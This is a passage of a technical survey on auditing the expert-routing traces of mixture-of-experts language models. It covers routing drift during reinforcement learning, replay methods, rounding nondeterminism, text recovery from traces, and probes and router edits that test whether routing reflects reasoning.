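| Plain GRPO | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| RSPO | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| PR-GRPO | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) introduces RSPO, which gives less weight to data whose routing has shifted. PR-GRPO, from Peng and colleagues, does this only for responses that scored below their group's average. The results show that the choice of training method can roughly halve the shift in routing.

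The router-shift values in the table don't show how many experts changed. In the toy layer with four experts, the shares were 0.25, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.22, and the router selected experts 1 and 3. If these two swap shares, the router-shift is 0.35, although the expert set is still {1, 3}. If expert 1 drops to 0.23 and expert 4 rises to 0.24, the router-shift is only 0.03, but the expert set becomes {3, 4}. The values in the table therefore can't be compared with the 10% reported by Zheng and colleagues, and an auditor who relies on expert sets would need both measures.

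### Why developers replay old routing choices

Unstable routing can make reinforcement learning fail. GRPO divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated the response. This ratio is meant to measure how much the model has changed. If the token passes through different experts in the two calculations, the ratio can jump even when the model has changed very little.

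Developers respond by storing and reusing expert choices, a method called routing replay. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two versions. In R2, the training program records its own choices before the update and reuses them afterwards, which removes routing differences caused by the update. In R3, it reuses the choices of the program that generated the response, which also removes routing differences between the two programs.

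R3, from Ma and colleagues, copies only the expert sets. The gate weights still come from the current router's scores, so the router can keep learning. In one experiment, a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with GRPO. Without R3, training collapsed after 60 steps, and the best average score on four mathematics tests was 62.2%. With R3, training ran for all 180 steps and the best average was 71.8%. Replay slowed training by about 3%. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with one expert per token, calls replay the most important change made for stable reinforcement learning in a mixture-of-experts model.

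Replay has drawbacks besides reducing speed. Zheng and colleagues, who had used the older version, argue that replay takes extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn. They replaced the ratio for each token with one for the whole response, which is much less sensitive to changes in a few tokens' experts, and trained stably without replay. Stored choices also go out of date as the router changes, so *PR2* (2026) tries to predict the router's next choices instead.

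Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, object that replay sends the training signal to the wrong experts. If the stored set for a token is {1, 3} but the current router would choose {3, 4}, replay trains expert 1 on the token but not expert 4. Their method leaves the routing alone and discards the 8% of responses whose expert use differs most between generation and training.

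In a test where generation and training ran at the same time, this method averaged 65.4% on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 60.9% for R3. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Jin and colleagues combined their filter with a correction for changed token probabilities and tested R3 without that correction. The correction alone scored 59.9%, so the filter seems to help.

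The filter would also miss two tokens that swapped all their experts, because it compares only how often each expert appears in the whole response. A filter that compared expert sets token by token might do better.

Replay also complicates auditing. During a training pass with replay, the logs show the stored expert sets, which may differ from those the current router would select. An auditor using training logs needs to know whether the developer used replay and, if so, which program originally selected the experts.

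### Does the same model give the same trace twice?

An auditor can avoid all the changes above by studying one fixed model, but rounding errors can still change its trace.

Suppose a program keeps only three significant digits after each addition. Expert 5's score is the sum of 1.00 and four terms of 0.004, so its exact value is 1.016. If the program starts with 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. The same happens three more times, and the final score is 1.00. If the program adds the four small terms first, it gets 0.016, and adding 1.00 gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02.

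Expert 6 scores 1.01 in both cases. If only one place in the expert set is left for the two experts, the first order of addition selects expert 6 and the second selects expert 5. Their outputs can be very different, so a tiny rounding error can greatly change the layer's output. Real programs usually keep more digits while adding, so their errors are smaller. But those errors accumulate through the layers, and one changed expert alters the hidden state that every later router receives.

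To measure the effect, Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for running models. They then fed the finished texts through Megatron, a program for training models. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed between the two programs in at least one expert, or around 6 of the 48 layers for an average token.

This 10% and the similar figure for reinforcement learning updates count different things. Zheng and colleagues counted individual experts, while Ma and colleagues counted whole decisions, each of which selects eight experts. If differing decisions usually differ by one expert, switching programs changes about 6 of a token's 384 expert choices, or 1.6%. A single reinforcement learning update changes about 38, so its effect is probably several times larger.

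The differences are also spread unevenly across tokens. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of differing, more than 99% of tokens would have a difference in at least one of the 48 layers. The actual figure, mentioned earlier, is 94%, so some tokens are unusually stable. Tokens with wide gaps between expert scores would behave this way.

These flips change the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Ma and colleagues measured the divergence between the token probabilities from Megatron and SGLang. It was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When they made Megatron reuse SGLang's expert choices, the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.00075, so changed experts explain almost 90% of the difference between the two models. Most tokens kept similar probabilities, but about ten times as many tokens in the mixture-of-experts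 model as in the dense model had probabilities that differed by a factor of more than two.

These rates are for two different programs, but a single program can also vary between runs. Two runs on the same machine should usually agree more closely, though an auditor would have to measure by how much.

Lower precision makes routing mismatches worse. Jin and colleagues generated responses with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones, so the weights used in the two steps were not exactly equal. Xiaomi generated with 4-bit expert weights and rounded the expert weights in the training program the same way. Small numerical differences could still change which experts were chosen, so Xiaomi also used R3, even though the router was frozen.

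Exact repetition is possible in principle. Jin and colleagues cite projects that make training and generating programs agree to the last bit, or make results independent of how many processors share a model. Such software prevents rounding differences, but it doesn't help an auditor whose logs come from an ordinary server.

### What an auditor needs to record

A trace is hard to interpret without a description of how someone produced it. The table lists the main items.

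| Item to record | How it can affect the trace |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, including the training step and any conversion to fewer bits | Each update can change many choices, and conversion changes the scores |
| Program and version, type of processor, and number of processors sharing the model | These determine the order of additions |
| Precision of the weights, hidden states and router scores | Fewer digits produce more ties and larger errors |
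| Number of requests handled together, and any reuse of stored results | The program may add in a different order, or return choices from an earlier run |
| Exact tokens, and any replayed expert choices | A different token changes all later routing, and replay overrides the router |

Tracking the model version is especially important in routing traces from reinforcement learning. In Xiaomi's training, a response that is unfinished when an update arrives continues under the new weights, so its trace can contain expert choices from several versions of the model. A change in routing partway through may then reflect the update instead of a change in the model's reasoning.

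Serving software often saves its computation for the beginning of a text and reuses it when another text begins the same way. Ma and colleagues save the expert choices along with it, which is efficient for long conversations. A new trace may therefore include expert choices from an earlier run with different batch conditions.

An auditor can estimate the noise by running the same text through the model several times under the conditions of interest and counting how many expert choices differ. The text should already be written, because if the model generates a new response each time, one changed expert choice can lead to a different word, and the traces can't be compared token by token after that.

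Logging the scores of the last selected expert and the first rejected one would also help, because it shows which choices were near-ties. Suppose two traces of the same text, one from SGLang and one from Megatron, differ in a single expert in layer 20. At the rates Ma and colleagues measured, this is unremarkable, especially if the two scores were almost equal. If the same expert replaces another across hundreds of tokens, with a wide gap between their scores each time, rounding is an unlikely cause, and the auditor should check whether both programs were running the same weights.

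## How much of a routing trace only repeats the text?

Much of a routing trace repeats the text. For one model, a decoder given only the expert choices recovered 91% of the tokens in short passages. But a trace that encodes every word can still vary with context, so an auditor who wants to learn about a model's reasoning first has to work out what routing the tokens alone would produce.

The problem is easy to miss because similar reasoning tends to come with similar words. Suppose a model checks its result in two solutions, and the routing in those passages looks alike. The router may be responding to the checking, or only to words such as "wait" and "verify" that appear in both. If it is responding only to the words, the auditor could have found the passages with a text search.

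The first layers of the *DeepSeek-V4* models use hash routing, a design that goes back to *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021). Their expert sets depend only on the token, so these layers could be used to check audit methods. If a method finds signs of planning in them, it is detecting vocabulary instead.

### Recovering the words from the experts

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much of a text someone could reconstruct from a leaked trace. They used gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. They ran 100 million tokens of web pages through it in 32-token passages, then trained separate neural networks, called decoders, to predict the tokens from the sets of selected experts, without router scores or gate weights.

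The simpler decoder predicted each token from only that token's 96 expert choices. Its first guess was right 63.1% of the time, and the correct token was among its top ten guesses 84.3% of the time.

The better decoder was a transformer that read the traces of all 32 tokens in a passage together. It represented each expert set as a row of 32 digits, with a 1 for each selected expert and a 0 for the others. It merged the 24 rows for each token, then combined information from earlier and later tokens in the passage. On 10 million new tokens, its first guess was right 91.2% of the time, or about three errors per passage.

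The extra 28 points could have two sources. The decoder can predict a word from its neighbours, and the neighbours' routing can also reveal the context, which helps explain why a token went to unusual experts. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so 63.1% is the better guide to how much a token's own expert choices reveal, at least to a simple decoder.

Deleting the text but keeping the trace does little to protect privacy, and Nuriyev and Kulp recommend treating the two as equally sensitive. Replacing some expert choices with random ones made text recovery less accurate but didn't prevent it. They did not measure accuracy on long texts, on traces with missing layers, or with a decoder trained on a different model.

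### What high accuracy leaves open

If a decoder can accurately recover the words from a routing trace, the trace contains the words, but it may also contain other information. Suppose a router selects two experts per token, and a text contains only the words "bank" and "apple". The router always selects expert 1 for "bank" and expert 2 for "apple". It also selects expert 3 if the passage is about business, or expert 4 if it is about nature. A decoder could identify every word, and the trace would also reveal the topic. If the router always selected expert 3 as the other expert, the decoder would be just as accurate, but the trace would reveal only the word.

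Information theory separates the two parts. Entropy, H, measures how much something varies, in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If X is a token and R is its trace, then

H(R) = I(R; X) + H(R | X)

I(R; X) is the variation in the trace that token identity accounts for, and H(R | X) is the variation that remains among occurrences of the same token. If both words and both topics are equally common in the example, H(R) is 2 bits, one from the word and one from the topic. If expert 3 is always in second place, the topic contributes 0 bits. The accuracy Nuriyev and Kulp report is evidence about I(R; X), but an auditor mainly needs to know H(R | X).

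The entropy estimates can't show how much of a routing trace only repeats the text. Identifying one of 201,088 vocabulary items takes at most 17.6 bits, and the estimates for the 24 layers add up to 206 bits per token. But that sum counts information again each time another layer repeats it, so the difference doesn't show how much room is left for other information. If all the layers carried the same information, the true total would be only about 8.6 bits. Some repetition certainly occurs, because the expert sets in layers 1 to 7 are strongly related to one another.

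Direct comparisons are more informative. In their "apple" test, Wang and colleagues used the same model and found that context changes some of its expert choices, so the trace contains more than token identity.

But the context is also text, so anyone with the model's weights and the complete text, including the prompt, can recompute the trace, apart from rounding differences. Strictly speaking, the trace then adds no information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing* why a representation computed from a text can still be useful. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but a reader without the key can use only the readable one. They therefore measure usable information, which is what a chosen kind of predictor, such as a linear one, can extract. A trace could likewise help an auditor by making something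 easy to detect that is hard to find in the text.

### Comparing traces at matching tokens

The most direct control is to compare traces only where both texts have the same token, so that vocabulary can't explain a difference in routing. Chen and colleagues compared routing at fixed answer markers, and the traces could still be used to tell different mathematics problems apart. Token identity therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't reveal hidden reasoning, because an auditor who has the prompt can already read the problem there.

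Strict matching also leaves little text to compare. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compared neurons across groups of texts, but only 6 to 11 vocabulary items occurred in every group, and they made up 9% to 16% of the tokens. In OLMoE, texts from different domains shared 24% of their most important neurons when all tokens were counted, and 48% when only the matching items were counted. These items are probably mostly punctuation and words such as "the", so the results may not apply to how a model routes "therefore" or "check".

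### The similarity that shared tokens predict

An auditor can keep all the tokens by calculating how similar two traces should be if only the number of shared tokens mattered. After lining up the two texts,

expected similarity = p × s + (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of positions with the same token, s is the typical similarity at those positions, and d is the typical similarity where the tokens differ. The comparison of C programs by Hayashi and colleagues gives layer averages of s = 0.483 and d = 0.175.

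For two texts that share 30% of their aligned tokens, the expected similarity is 0.3 × 0.483 + 0.7 × 0.175 = 0.267, and for two that share 60%, it is 0.360. Shared tokens account for this entire rise of about a third, but an auditor who looked only at the totals might conclude that the second pair involved more similar reasoning.

An excess is the amount by which the measured similarity exceeds the expected one. Pair C in the table has one.

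| Pair of texts | Tokens shared | Similarity, same token | Similarity, different tokens | Overall similarity | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.483 | 0.175 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 0.483 | 0.175 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0 |
| C | 30% | 0.578 | 0.257 | 0.353 | 0.267 | 0.086 |

Routing in pair C is almost as similar as in pair B, though pair C shares only half as many tokens. Its routing is more alike than pair B's both where the tokens match and where they differ, so the number of shared tokens can't explain the extra similarity. Similar reasoning might explain it, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

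### What else can produce an excess

The two similarity values for pair C are real, and shared text probably explains them. They come from the 20 pairs of programs that Hayashi and colleagues followed from the point where the texts split, and 200 tokens later they had fallen to 0.294 and 0.086. With 30% of tokens still shared, the overall similarity would be 0.148, or 0.119 below the expected value. The same programs would go from a clear excess to a clear deficit simply because the shared text lay further back. (The real programs shared fewer tokens, 20% just after the split and 2% later.)

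The baseline's values for s and d come from programs that all answered one prompt, so they already include some effect of shared context. The baseline of 0.267 is therefore probably too high for texts with unrelated prompts, and an excess could go unnoticed.

Shared context also strongly affects routing in other kinds of output. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair software, and compared outputs by how much gate weight each expert received. Two long outputs from the same starting point had more similar routing than two from different starting points 88% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 98% for the opening tokens and 58% for the final ones.

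Comparing several answers to the same question removes much of this effect. The answers share a prompt, so it can't explain why two of them are more like each other than like a third. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar control in *Beyond the Trace*, where they swap traces between answers to one question when testing a readout of reasoning against token counts. But two answers can still have similar routing because the model wrote similar sentences earlier in both.

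Similarity also depends on which kinds of tokens match. When Hayashi and colleagues compared versions of the same program, similarity averaged 0.685 at matching keywords and 0.522 at matching numbers. If two texts share 60% of their tokens, their expected similarity is therefore 0.10 higher when all the shared tokens are keywords than when they are all numbers, a difference larger than pair C's whole excess.

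An auditor can correct for this by estimating s separately for each vocabulary item. Doing the same for d is impractical because a vocabulary of 200,000 items has about 20 billion possible pairs. The auditor would have to group similar items instead. The reference texts should also cover the same subject as the texts under study, since a model can route many different tokens to the same few experts when the subject is narrow.

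### Predicting from the words first

Another control tests whether the trace does better than the text at a task such as picking the best of several answers. So far the two have done about equally well. In the software study, Chen and colleagues had agents attempt each repair several times and selected the attempt whose routing agreed most with the others. With the gpt-oss models, this solved 48.2% of tasks, compared with 48.0% when they selected by agreement in the text and 44.9% when they picked at random. Results were similar in the earlier study of fixed tokens by Chen and colleagues, where selection by routing scored 73.9% on mathematics and science questions and a majority vote over the written answers scored 73.6%.

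The trace and the text can score equally well and still hold different information, because each may succeed on different tasks. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by training one predictor on the baseline alone, here the words, and another on the words and the representation together. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds.

Suppose an auditor wants to tell whether a model is planning or checking in each of 100 passages. A predictor that uses only the words gets 70 right. One that uses only the trace gets 60 right, including 20 that the first predictor got wrong. A predictor using both could get up to 90 right, so the trace could add as many as 20 correct answers even though it scores 10 lower than the words on its own.

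In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues made the separate comparison. They predicted which of six kinds of reasoning step a passage contained and scored the predictions with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each kind equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Information used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Router scores | 0.709 |
| Token embeddings, the hidden states before any context | 0.624 |
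| Weighted word counts | 0.566 |
| Position in the response | 0.124 |

The router scores did best, and the opening words of a passage don't explain why. Without the first five tokens of each passage, the scores reached 0.677 on passages of at least six tokens, compared with 0.693 for the same passages in full. The gap of 0.085 between router scores and embeddings doesn't measure how much a trace would add to the text, because Wang and colleagues didn't combine router scores with embeddings in this comparison, and router scores contain more detail than expert sets.

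The text predictors were also at a disadvantage. Word counts ignore word order, and the embeddings lack the context that the router scores contain. A language model that read the passages would be a much stronger baseline. The router scores might be unable to beat it on these labels, because GPT-5.5 assigned them by reading the text.

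## Can routing traces show reasoning that the written text leaves out?

Routing traces can show reasoning that the written text leaves out, to some extent. Expert use can help identify attempts that are going wrong when simple counts of the written words can't. It is much harder to show that a particular expert represents a particular kind of reasoning, or that the model's answer depends on what its routing seems to encode.

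The text can leave out reasoning only in a limited sense, because a model computes its routing from the prompt and the words written so far. But a trace might show, for example, that a model is stuck well before the model writes that it is.

### Turning a hidden state into 64 readings

In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen and colleagues built a readout called J64, which turns a hidden state into 64 numbers with names such as "caution" or "constraint". J64 is based on the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state in a middle layer affects the words a model could write later. The lens gives each vocabulary item a direction. If a hidden state lies far along the direction for "constraint", the model could go on to write about constraints, even if it never does.

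The vocabulary has about 200,000 items, which gives far too many directions to monitor. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers sampled 400 hidden states from the model's solutions to 24 competition problems and approximated each as a mix of 25 directions. They kept the 512 directions with the most total weight and went through them from most to least weight. A direction joined an existing group if its cosine similarity to that group's representative was above 0.7. Otherwise, it started a new group. Each of the first 64 groups became an axis, calculated as a weighted average of the group's members.

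This procedure used no information about which solutions were correct. The researchers named the axes afterwards, and 26 of them only mark the type of text, such as digits or a non-English script.

The readings for a hidden state h are

J64(h) = A⁺(h − μ)

where A holds the 64 axes, μ is the average hidden state on some neutral text, and A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which separates axes that overlap. Suppose "caution" is (1, 0), "constraint" is (0.6, 0.8), and h − μ is (1, 0). Simply projecting the state onto each axis would give 1 for caution and 0.6 for constraint, although the state contains only caution. The pseudo-inverse gives 1 and 0.

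Some evidence supports the axis names. An axis's reading rises by an average of 1.3 standard deviations at words from its own family, such as "careful" for caution, and hardly changes at words from other axes' families.

Chen and colleagues also report that 99.6% of an axis's high readings have no family word within eight tokens. This is weaker evidence of unwritten reasoning than it seems. The family words occur at most 0.7 times per thousand tokens, so about 99% of randomly chosen positions would have none within eight tokens either.

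### Does the readout add to the words?

To test whether J64 adds information beyond the text, the researchers predicted which of a model's attempts at a problem would succeed. The baseline used counts of 3,000 common tokens. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a successful attempt above a failed one at the same problem, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b at its three settings for reasoning effort. The last column is for R64, a version that uses only routing.

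| Effort | Token counts | Token counts and J64 | Gain from J64 | Gain from R64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.584 | 0.718 | 0.135 | 0.128 |
| Medium | 0.586 | 0.715 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| High | 0.730 | 0.827 | 0.096 | 0.093 |

An attempt counts as successful only if the model finishes and gets the right answer. At high effort, 41% of attempts hit the length limit. When unfinished attempts were treated differently, the gain at high effort was no longer clearly above zero for either version. Some of that gain therefore seems to come from recognising attempts that never end, which is useful but provides little evidence about how the model reasons.

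In the larger gpt-oss-120b, adding J64 to the token counts brought no gain, even though J64 alone scored 0.76 to 0.87 and the token counts alone scored 0.59 to 0.72. A good predictor with both inputs should do at least as well as J64 alone, so the lack of gain probably comes from how the researchers fitted the combined predictor, as they suggest.

The bigger limitation is the baseline, which uses token counts and so ignores word order. Chen and colleagues leave baselines that use word order to future work. Until someone tests one, J64 may be detecting things that a careful reader could find in the text.

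### Approximating the readout from routing

Computing J64 requires hidden states, which most serving software doesn't save, so the finished text must be run through the model again. R64 avoids this second pass. For each expert in three layers of gpt-oss-20b, it averages the gate weight over all tokens in an attempt. It also measures how evenly the gate weights are spread in each layer. With 32 experts per layer, this gives 3 × 32 + 3 = 99 numbers, which a linear regression uses to predict the 64 readings.

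Over whole attempts, the median correlation between R64's predictions and the real readings was 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model and effort setting. It was about zero when the researchers shuffled the routing records between attempts. After they controlled for token counts and length, routing explained about 8% of the remaining variation in the readings. That share fell to 1% to 2% when they swapped records between attempts at the same problem.

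R64 uses gate weights, so these results don't show that the expert sets alone would be enough. The prediction also doesn't depend on the names of the axes. When the researchers skipped the 64 readings and chose the best of 64 answers directly from the routing numbers, they did about as well on average. The readings make the prediction easier to interpret, but its success doesn't prove that the interpretation is right.

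The researchers also used both versions to stop bad attempts early. Every 256 tokens, a classifier estimates the risk of failure, s, and a running total accumulates the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − κ)

where κ is the median risk in the training data. Suppose κ is 0.5 and three successive risks are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The total goes from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.25, the program abandons the attempt after the third estimate and starts again.

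The control used the same rule but swapped the risk estimates between attempts at the same problem. The table gives accuracy in percent. A token budget of 1.4 means 1.4 times as many tokens as an average attempt uses.

| Model | Token budget | One attempt | Control | J64 | R64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 1.2 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 1.4 | 56.8 | 57.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 |
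| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 2.0 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.4 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 80.1 |

Across both models and all budgets, J64 and R64 both beat the control, J64 by 1.1 to 5.9 points and R64 by 0.9 to 3.2. In Qwen3, R64 did as well as J64. In gpt-oss-20b, it did better than J64 at the smallest budget and worse at the larger ones. These results come mainly from replaying stored attempts, so they don't show that the method works in a live system.

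### Can one label describe an expert?

R64 combines many experts, but an auditor often wants to describe what a single expert does. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that this is usually possible. They labelled every expert in several layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they found the 20 passages where its output, scaled by its gate weight, was largest, and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. Many of the labels are narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

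In a second step, a language model tested each label by judging which of 20 new passages fitted it. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which is lower when a label misses more of the expert's passages or wrongly includes more of the others.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach a different conclusion. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they estimated which 20 features did most to get it selected. They had a language model describe these features, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

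Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert with one topic would have a single group, and random assignment would give about 16.6, so the features are somewhat related but far too varied for one label. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions in C code and to names of herbs and spices.

The number of groups partly depends on how finely the researchers divide meanings. Closing a bracket in LaTeX and closing one in Python could fall into different groups, even though an expert might do the same thing in both cases. Lasy and colleagues similarly suggest that experts may bring together inputs that need similar processing.

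They also suggest why one expert might receive unrelated topics. If a training batch contains few topics, load balancing pushes the router to spread each topic over many experts, so each expert receives pieces of several topics.

### Why the label scores differ

Lasy and colleagues wrote longer descriptions that combine up to 45 features per expert. These scored an F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of each expert's most frequent tokens. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. These scores can't be compared directly with Herbst and colleagues' 0.8 because the tests are very different.

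| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test passages for the expert | Chosen from those where its output was largest | Any passage with a token routed to it |
| Passages for the expert / others | 10 / 10 | 15 / 85 |
| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| What counts as a fit | A rough match | A match to the specific context |

The mix of passages alone makes a large difference. Suppose a label catches 80% of an expert's passages and wrongly includes 20% of the others. With 10 of each, it gets 8 right, misses 2 and wrongly includes 2, for an F1 of

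2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 2 + 2) = 0.80

With 15 positive cases and 85 negative ones, the same label correctly includes 12, misses 3 and wrongly includes 17, so its F1 score is only 24 / 44 = 0.55.

The labelling method of Herbst and colleagues scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE in a test by Lasy and colleagues. One likely reason is that a label based on an expert's strongest outputs leaves out its more ordinary uses. Both results can therefore be right, because an expert can have a recognisable main role and still be used mostly for other things.

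Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts by writing sentences in which an expert with a given label should be active and promote a particular word. In "the elephant in the room", for example, one expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". The expert was usually the largest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight. In sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

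The comparison supports the labels, but two of its numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. OLMoE's router picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer, so a selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically among the top eight, and a random choice would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and testing them, for example by removing the expert.

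Even a good label for an expert can mislead an auditor who infers what the model is doing from that expert's selection. Suppose a model is checking its work in 5% of tokens, and the router selects expert 17 for 60% of those tokens and for 12.5% of all tokens. When expert 17 appears in the trace, the probability that the model is checking its work is 0.05 × 0.60 / 0.125 = 24%. That is almost five times the usual rate, but it leaves a 76% chance that the model is doing something else.

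### Groups of experts and kinds of reasoning

Groups of experts are more reliable signs of reasoning than single experts. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues listed the ten experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B whose selection rose most during each kind of reasoning step. They did this for six datasets, from mathematics to common sense. For each of planning, checking and concluding, six of the ten experts were the same in all six datasets.

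They then used ten experts found on one dataset to recognise steps in another. The average AUC was 0.77, with 0.86 for checking but 0.63 for carrying out a derivation. Leaving out the first five tokens of each step lowered the average to 0.72, so opening words such as "Wait" don't explain most of the result, although later words could.

Olson and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1. A sparse-autoencoder feature that was strongly active at "Wait" also responded to words such as "probably" and "attempt". The model sent most of these words to a small set of experts. This suggests that the experts respond to uncertainty and not just to one word, but the uncertainty is still visible in the text.

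### Does changing the routing change the reasoning?

Editing the router's scores can test whether an expert labeled as a checking expert actually contributes to checking, which observation alone can't do. If the expert only happens to be active during checking, forcing the model to use or avoid it should have no particular effect on checking.

In their first editing test, Chen and colleagues raised the scores of experts in gpt-oss-20b whose outputs pushed the hidden state towards splitting a problem into cases. Accuracy on ten competition problems fell from 38% to zero, and 98% of attempts reached the length limit. An equally strong edit to unrelated experts did as much damage. But the targeted edit also made the model write long series of headings such as "Case 72", with 100 in one attempt, while none of the 160 attempts with the unrelated edit contained any.

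In the second test, the researchers suppressed five experts that were used unusually often midway through failed attempts. On 12 problems, accuracy was 38.0% without an edit, 40.6% with those five suppressed, and 35.9% with random experts suppressed instead. Each figure comes from 192 attempts, so the gain over the unedited model is five more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The effect on length was clearer, as suppressing the five experts shortened answers by 46 tokens on average, while suppressing random experts lengthened them by 48.

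In one geometry problem, the edited model worked with exact expressions, whereas the original had guessed from decimals. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model "hovering" less over the problem's requirements. However, only one of the five experts had the J64 profile on which they base that interpretation. The other four were in the group only because failed attempts used them more.

Wang and colleagues obtained larger effects by changing the scores of experts associated with planning, checking or restating. Across four models and four tests, this shortened the output by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Changing the scores of the same number of randomly chosen experts lengthened the output in 14 of 16 cases.

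This shows that the choice of experts to edit matters, but the random control is too weak to show that the reasoning labels are correct. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of labelled experts on development problems and kept those that worked best. A fairer control would choose the best of several random groups in the same way.

### A change in judgement that ignores the evidence

An edit can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the information in the routing. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) tested this with nine models that judged whether a step in a solution was correct. It used 290 pairs of solutions, each with one solution that was correct up to that step and one that made its first mistake there. It measured the judgement by a margin M, which is positive when the model favours "incorrect" and negative when it favours "correct".

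While the model judged one solution, Du and colleagues replaced its router scores with scores recorded on another, leaving the text unchanged. If the model's judgement depends on what routing encodes about correctness, scores from an incorrect step should raise M, and scores from a correct step should lower it.

Swapping scores within a pair can't establish this. Suppose the margin M is −2 for the correct step and +2 for the incorrect one, and any replacement disturbs the model and halves both margins, to −1 and +1. Each margin moves towards the other step's original value, as it would if the routing carried the judgement, even though the content of the replacement scores made no difference.

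Du and colleagues therefore kept one solution fixed and tried scores from a correct and an incorrect step of another problem:

D = M(scores from the incorrect step) − M(scores from the correct step)

In the example, the correct step's margin is −1 with either set of scores, so D is zero.

| Result | Models, of nine |
|---|---|
| Router scores distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones | 8 |
| Replacing router scores in all layers changes the judgement | 9 |
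| D is clearly positive when router scores change in one layer | 0 |
| D is clearly positive when router scores change in all layers | 1 |
| D is clearly positive when the hidden state changes in one layer | 8 |

The last row shows that the test can detect a dependence on correctness. In six models, the possible range of D for router scores in all layers was also below 15% of the total effect of changing those scores, so the dependence is probably small in those models rather than just hard to measure.

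Routing thus contains information about correctness, but that information hardly affects the model's judgement through the choice and weighting of experts. The model may instead get it directly from the hidden state. An auditor could still use routing to detect errors. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) similarly reports that simple routing statistics track the quality of reasoning steps, as judged by separate verifier models, in three mixture-of-experts models. But detecting an error from a routing trace doesn't show that the routing caused it.

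### Routers choose poorly when the next word is uncertain

Even a clear trace may not show which experts the model needed. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026) took correct solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they kept the text and weights fixed and replaced the final layer's expert set with 32 alternatives of the same size, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probability of the solution's next token under the different sets.

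| Average probability with the alternative sets | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best of 33 | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For the most uncertain tokens, the best alternative raised the probability of the next word by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was 20.8 points in OLMoE, and 11.8 and 24.9 points in two other models.

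The gap overstates how badly the router does, because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the results. Even a fairly good set would usually lose to the best of 32 others. The router's set came first 0.8% of the time, less than the 3% expected by chance, but it was in the top ten slightly more often than chance (37% compared with 30%). Overall, its choice was about as good as an average alternative. On these tokens, the router's ranking of its leading experts seems to be of little use in predicting which combination will work best.

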